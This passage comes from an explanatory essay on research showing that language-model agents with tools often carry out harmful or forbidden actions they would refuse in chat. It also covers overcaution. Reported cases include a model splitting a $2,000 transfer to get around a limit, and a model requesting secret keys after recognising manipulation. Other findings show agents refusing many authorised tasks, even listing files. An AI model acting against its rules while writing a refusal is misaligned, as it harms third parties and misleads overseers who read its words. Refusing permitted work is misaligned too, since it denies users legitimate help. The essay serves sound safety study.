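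They also tested the steps in between. Telling a model that it was an autonomous agent, without giving it tools, made little difference. Showing it the tools had a larger effect, even when it was told to answer in ordinary prose. Showing the tools accounted for 35% to 88% of the total drop. The range was 23% to 62% when the researchers also removed a line in the system prompt telling the model to issue tool calls.

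The same thing can happen when the request isn't sinister. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports tests in which two older open models were told that no bank transfer could exceed $1,000 and that splitting a larger payment was also forbidden. In one test, the model was asked to move $2,000 as an internal correction. Without tools, it replied that this was over the limit, but with tools it made two transfers of $1,000.

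In the tests with tools, Llama 3.1 broke the rules in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed, and Mistral 7B in 0% to 76%. The paper's summary describes both models as perfectly compliant in chat, but its results show that Mistral's chat advice broke the rules in up to 18% of cases. On requests that involved some arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer 82% of the time but completed one only 41% of the time, so a bank that counted only completed transfers would miss half of the attempts.

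### Why a refusal may not carry over

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that safety training has mostly taught models what to write. People rate a model's text and training rewards good refusals, but the model may choose tools through partly separate processes. They call this the dual pathway hypothesis and did not test it directly. They also found that adding a few sentences about checking authorisation to the system prompt reduced forbidden calls in all six models, which is evidence against a complete separation.

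Models with tools still seem to recognize harmful requests, even when they don't refuse them. Rodríguez and colleagues examined the models' internal activity just before they began to reply. A measure of harmfulness that the researchers had derived from chats still separated harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well when the models had tools. In chat, the models refused even requests that scored low on this measure, but with tools they tended to refuse only those that scored high.

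Gupta and colleagues looked for an internal signal associated with refusal. It was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models (all but Llama). In all five, a weaker signal made an unsafe call more likely. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented 90% of unsafe calls in Gemma but only 13% to 34% in the other four models, which suggests that the weaker signal was not the whole cause. The calls were prevented mostly because the model then made no call at all. Strengthening the signal further was no better as a safeguard. In Mistral and Llama, a setting strong enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of the harmless ones.

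The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model acts more than whether it acts safely. Its weakening may not be specific to refusal. Rodríguez and colleagues saw a comparable shift in their models, but the models' internal activity had moved about as far in randomly chosen directions. Any large change to the prompt might have the same effect.

If models refuse harmful requests in writing but still make the tool calls because they were trained on text, more training on text should do little to change their tool calls. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested this on seven small open models with a tool that fetches a web page from its address. Before the extra training, 33.6% of the calls the models made for harmful requests came with a written refusal. The researchers then trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless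 requests paired with ordinary answers. None of the examples contained a tool call.

In three models, the training carried over to tool calls. The rate of harmful calls fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo, 54.8 in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B, and these models still fetched the page for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. However, Llama-3.1-8B also still fetched pages for about half of the harmful requests. In the other four models, the training damaged tool use in general. Two of them stopped calling the tool for harmless requests, and one produced the same tool-call text repeatedly.

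In this pilot, the researchers trained each model once, with one recipe and one random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run), so a second run might give different results. None of the models had more than 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The tool could only read pages, which is closer to a librarian's search than to a log-in, so the pilot does not show whether the same training would stop a payment or a deletion. It does make the strong version of the dual pathway hypothesis unlikely, because training on words alone sometimes changed what a model did.

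Nobody has established where in training the gap begins. It could come from the original training on large amounts of text, safety training, tool-use training, or some combination.

### Simulated tools and older models

No real patient or bank customer was at risk in these experiments. Cartagena and Teixeira's tools returned data without requiring a password, and a real hospital's systems would block many of the same calls. A model may also behave differently if it expects such protection. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning identified the prompt as an attempt to manipulate it, but the model still requested four secret passwords and keys because it reasoned that the tools had their own access controls. The researchers' software did block those requests, but the model had no way of knowing that it would, and in other runs nothing blocked the model's requests.

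Results also depend heavily on the prompt. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs with the safety prompt and in 16% with the prompt that encouraged tool use. A tester who used only one of these prompts could have judged the model fairly safe or very dangerous, depending on which one they chose. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the versions with tools also named particular tools, while the chat versions did not, so some of the gap may come from the wording.

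High refusal rates in chat can also mislead. In the chat condition of Rodríguez and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-20b refused nearly every harmful request, but it also refused about 60% of the harmless ones. A model that refuses so much in chat has more room for its refusal rate to drop when it gets the same requests as tasks.

Most of the models are also old or small. Gupta and colleagues used open models from 2024 and 2025, and Rodríguez and colleagues switched off the reasoning that many current models do before they act. OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5.2. So these studies are better evidence that a refusal can fail to carry over than of how often this happens in current products.

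### Current models and excessive caution

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) includes stronger models and tests systems that handle images as well as text. Every model failed to refuse harmful requests more often when it used tools, though the increase was much smaller than in the older studies. Claude Opus 4.6, the most cautious model without tools, went from failing to refuse 13.6% of harmful requests to 18.1% with tools. The average for the commercial models rose from 22.1% to 26.3%.

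Developers report progress but rarely compare how a model handles the same request as a question and as a task. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles harmful requests to agents more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless requests overall. *Claude Code*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives a refusal rate of 96.72% for malicious coding tasks and a success rate of 92.75% for harmless and ambiguous ones. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 responded slightly worse to single harmful questions in chat than its other recent models did, and tested the misuse of agents separately. Separate tests cannot show whether a model that refuses a question would also refuse the matching task.

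They also don't show whether a model can tell a forbidden task from a lawful one that looks similar. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 sets of related tasks. Each set included an authorised task that looked risky and an unauthorised one that looked routine. These closely resemble Dana's lawful request and the log-in to the partner's account, and as in Dana's case, the agent often had to discover the decisive fact while it worked.

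| Model | Authorised tasks completed, though they looked risky | Unauthorised tasks handled safely, though they looked routine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.6% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Grok-4.5 | 52.0% | 95.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |

All five models were good at avoiding unauthorised acts, but only two completed more than half of the authorised tasks. An "uncensored" version of another model, Qwen3.8-27B, completed 90.2% of the authorised tasks, compared with 37.1% for the ordinary version, so caution probably explains much of the shortfall, though some failures may reflect a lack of skill. The uncensored version handled only 66.4% of the unauthorised tasks safely, compared with 97.4% for the ordinary version.

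Agents can be made safer without losing this much usefulness. Yang and colleagues trained a small add-on that revises an agent's reasoning just before it acts, using what the agent has learned so far about permissions and consequences. On average across ten systems, the add-on raised the completion of authorised tasks by 18.2 points and the blocking of unauthorised acts by 5.4 points. This supports basing refusals on the user's authority, because evidence about permission improved both scores, while general caution blocks more unauthorised acts but completes fewer authorised tasks.

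Other attempts to make agents more careful have had side effects. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity tasks much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. In *The A-R Behavioral Space* (2026), Yu, Carroll and Bentley required models to write a security reflection before acting. One model, deepseek-chat, went from carrying out 43% of malicious tasks to none, and still did all of the plainly legitimate ones. With the reflection step, Llama 3.1 refused half of the legitimate tasks, including a request to list the files in a test folder. There were only ten legitimate tasks, so the exact figure means little.

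Earlier refusals can also make a model refuse more. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers put examples of refusals before ordinary tasks. With no examples, six of the seven models wrongly refused fewer than 1% of the tasks. After 20 examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused 14.8%, although one of the Qwen models still refused under 1%. An assistant that has refused to break into the partner's account has good reason to be careful about Dana's next request concerning that account, but no reason to refuse to book Dana a train.

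### What a written refusal proves

Suppose the former partner sues, and the AI company produces a transcript in which its assistant tells Dana that it can't help her get into the account. That refusal is no evidence that the agent stayed out of the account, because models have written such refusals in the same run as the forbidden tool call. If the agent logged in, the partner suffered the intrusion regardless of what the assistant told Dana.

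The relevant evidence is the record of tool calls and their results, together with the email provider's own log. A court would need the results because a call blocked by other software would not have opened anything. The agent's refusal would not help Dana either, since Dana asked for the break-in and intended it. Dana might even read the refusal, give up the plan and never learn that the agent had already carried it out.

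The refusal could also hurt the company's case. If a court treated an agent as knowing whatever its records contain, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, a written refusal made before the agent acted would be strong evidence that it had already recognised the request as wrongful. The refusal would prove much less on a claim of aiding and abetting, because it doesn't show that any employee knew about Dana.

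In a negligence claim, the partner could argue that the company should have tested what its agent does as well as what it writes. By February 2026, researchers had published evidence that the two can differ, so a company that later released an agent tested only in chat would struggle to argue that the failure was unforeseeable. The partner could make the same argument about monitoring, because a company that searches its logs only for conversations without a refusal will miss the sessions in which the agent refused and acted anyway.
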